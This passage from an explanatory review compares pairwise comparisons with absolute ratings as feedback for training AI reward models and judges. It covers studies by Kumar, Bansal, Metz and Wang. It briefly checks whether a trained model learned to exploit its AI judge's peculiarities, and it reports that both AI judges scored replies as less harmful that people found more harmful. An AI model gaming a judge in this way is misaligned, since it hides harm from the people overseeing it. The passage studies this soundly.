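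In one format, the judge scored each reply by itself on the two scales. In the other, it saw a human's reply to the same person and rated how the AI reply differed from it on each scale, from −2 to +2. The researchers tested both formats on 300 situations with six replies each. The two judges' preferences among the replies correlated at 0.71 when they made comparisons and at 0.36 when they scored replies separately. The comparisons matched the majority of human rankings slightly better, at 73% against 63% to 69% for the separate scores.

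Some of the advantage probably came from asking more often, because the reward based on comparisons averages judgments made in two orders. If the errors in the two orders were independent, a single order would have given a correlation of about 0.55, still well above 0.36. A bias that Gemma and Qwen share could also explain part of the agreement, but the human rankings make it unlikely to explain all of it.

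Separate scores did much better when the judges rated the quality of the advice. Their quality scores correlated at 0.59 among replies from one model and at 0.78 among replies from different models. This may be because an AI model's training data includes many judgments of helpful and unhelpful writing, but no settled standard for how challenging a reply must be to deserve a particular score. Human labellers may likewise need comparisons most for qualities they have rarely had to score.

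In these comparisons, the judge always had the same human reply as a reference and reported the size and direction of the difference. This is closer to direct assessment in translation, where the rater scores an output beside a human version, than to ordinary pairwise labeling, where the rater only picks a winner. The result supports giving a judge something to compare with, as Goffin and Olson's review did for ratings of people, but it doesn't support discarding the size of the difference.

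### What the trained systems did

Labels that agree better don't necessarily produce better AI systems. Metz and colleagues tested this directly with their simulated feedback. They trained reward models on six types of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, and then used the reward models to train agents on ten tasks, such as controlling a simulated walking robot or driving on a motorway. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Metz and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior.

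A reward model's match with the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent performed. On a humanoid robot control task, agents came close to expert performance even with reward models whose predictions correlated poorly with the true reward. On another task, agents did badly even though the predictions correlated well. Because the feedback came from a program, the experiment can't show which format suits people, but it does show that agreement figures alone aren't enough to decide which format a developer should use.

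Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest for each request. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, some by comparing the two answers and others by rating each one.

When people compared answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by a reward model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the model trained on ratings improved on the ordinary answers by 5.0 points, and the model trained on comparisons by 4.3. The researchers conclude that each way of evaluating favours the system trained in the same format.

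That conclusion depends on a 0.7-point difference, which is far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 requests. The figures fit equally well with the simpler explanation that training on comparisons was better by one test and about as good by the other. The 5.9-point lead in the first test is only about twice its standard error.

The comparisons also cost more to collect, at $600 versus $150 for the ratings. Asking for each comparison in both orders filtered out those that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't make consistently, but the ratings had no similar filter. A developer with $600 could have collected four ratings of each answer and averaged them. The experiment shows that carefully filtered AI comparisons can train a useful reward model, but it doesn't show that they are better value than ratings.

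Kumar and colleagues came closer to a fair test by changing the form of the judgment while keeping the candidate replies the same. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote six replies for each of 1,825 situations. Gemma chose the best one, either by comparing the replies or by scoring them separately. In one pair of experiments "best" meant closest in approach to a human's reply, and in the other it meant highest in quality. The researchers then trained Olmo on the chosen replies. The table shows the average of Gemma's and Qwen's judgments for each of the four resulting models.

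| How Gemma chose the training replies | Suitable approach | Challenged the person when warranted | Gain in truthfulness, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the human approach, by comparison | 33.3% | 40.5% | 0.39 |
| Closest to the human approach, by separate scores | 32.2% | 35.1% | 0.21 |
| Highest quality, by comparison | 28.4% | 30.9% | 0.28 |
| Highest quality, by separate scores | 26.3% | 31.6% | 0.29 |

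Comparison helped when Gemma had to match an approach but made little difference for quality. This fits the earlier result that separate scores were less reliable for approach than for quality. However, each row comes from a single training run, and the judges were AI models, one of which had also chosen the replies. The researchers also used comparisons to help select the situations, which may have given that format a small advantage.

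They repeated the test of approach using reinforcement learning, this time with three training runs for each format. Rewards from comparisons raised truthfulness by 0.50 points, while rewards from separate scores raised it by 0.31. The share of replies with a suitable approach was 32.2% with comparisons and 30.1% with separate scores, a difference no larger than one might expect between runs.

### Rewards from written criteria

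The same project also trained models on absolute ratings, without any comparisons. Gemma scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five written criteria: whether its tone suited the person, whether it showed an understanding of the situation, whether it was truthful and held the person accountable, whether it could do harm, and whether it was needlessly long. The reward was the average, with the scores for harm and length reversed. In schools, comparative judgment was supposed to replace this method of rating work against a mark scheme.

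The training procedure, GRPO, still compares replies. The model writes eight replies to each request, and GRPO subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward. If Gemma scores every reply to a request 1 point too low, the subtraction removes that error, along with any difference in difficulty between requests. A developer who trains this way can cancel the judge's severity using ordinary scores and keep the size of the gaps between replies, so she needs pairwise labels only if the judge makes smaller errors when comparing replies than when scoring them.

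Over 250 steps of training on the five criteria, the average score from Gemma, the judge that gave the reward, rose from 5.10 to 5.48. The average from Qwen, a judge that had no part in the reward, rose by a similar amount, from 5.05 to 5.46, so the model hadn't simply learned to exploit Gemma's peculiarities. Among the single-stage training methods, this one produced the largest gains in quality, including 0.64 points in truthfulness.

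The best results came from using both formats in turn. Kumar and colleagues first trained Olmo on the replies that comparisons had picked as closest to the human approach, then used the five criteria as a reward. The share of replies with a suitable approach rose from 32.6% after the first stage to 40.7% after the second, and the gain in truthfulness grew from 0.40 to 0.98 points. The model also challenged people in 6.4% of the cases where the judges thought no challenge was needed, up from 4.5%.

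The researchers then had 159 people with experience of giving advice evaluate the final model. The participants expected its replies to help more in the long run than the original Olmo's, and liked the two about equally as immediate responses. But they also thought the new replies were more harmful, while both AI judges had scored them as less harmful. Harm was one of the five criteria Gemma had scored in the second stage of training. Because the two AI judges agreed about harm, checking one against the other could not have revealed that people disagreed with both.

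Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to guide an AI system that generates videos of a robot carrying out an instruction. In 68 head-to-head comparisons, three annotators preferred these videos about 69% of the time, more than chance would explain, over videos guided by an earlier reward model trained only on scores. But the new reward model differed from the earlier one in several ways, including training on questions about what the videos showed, so the result doesn't show how much training on comparisons contributed.
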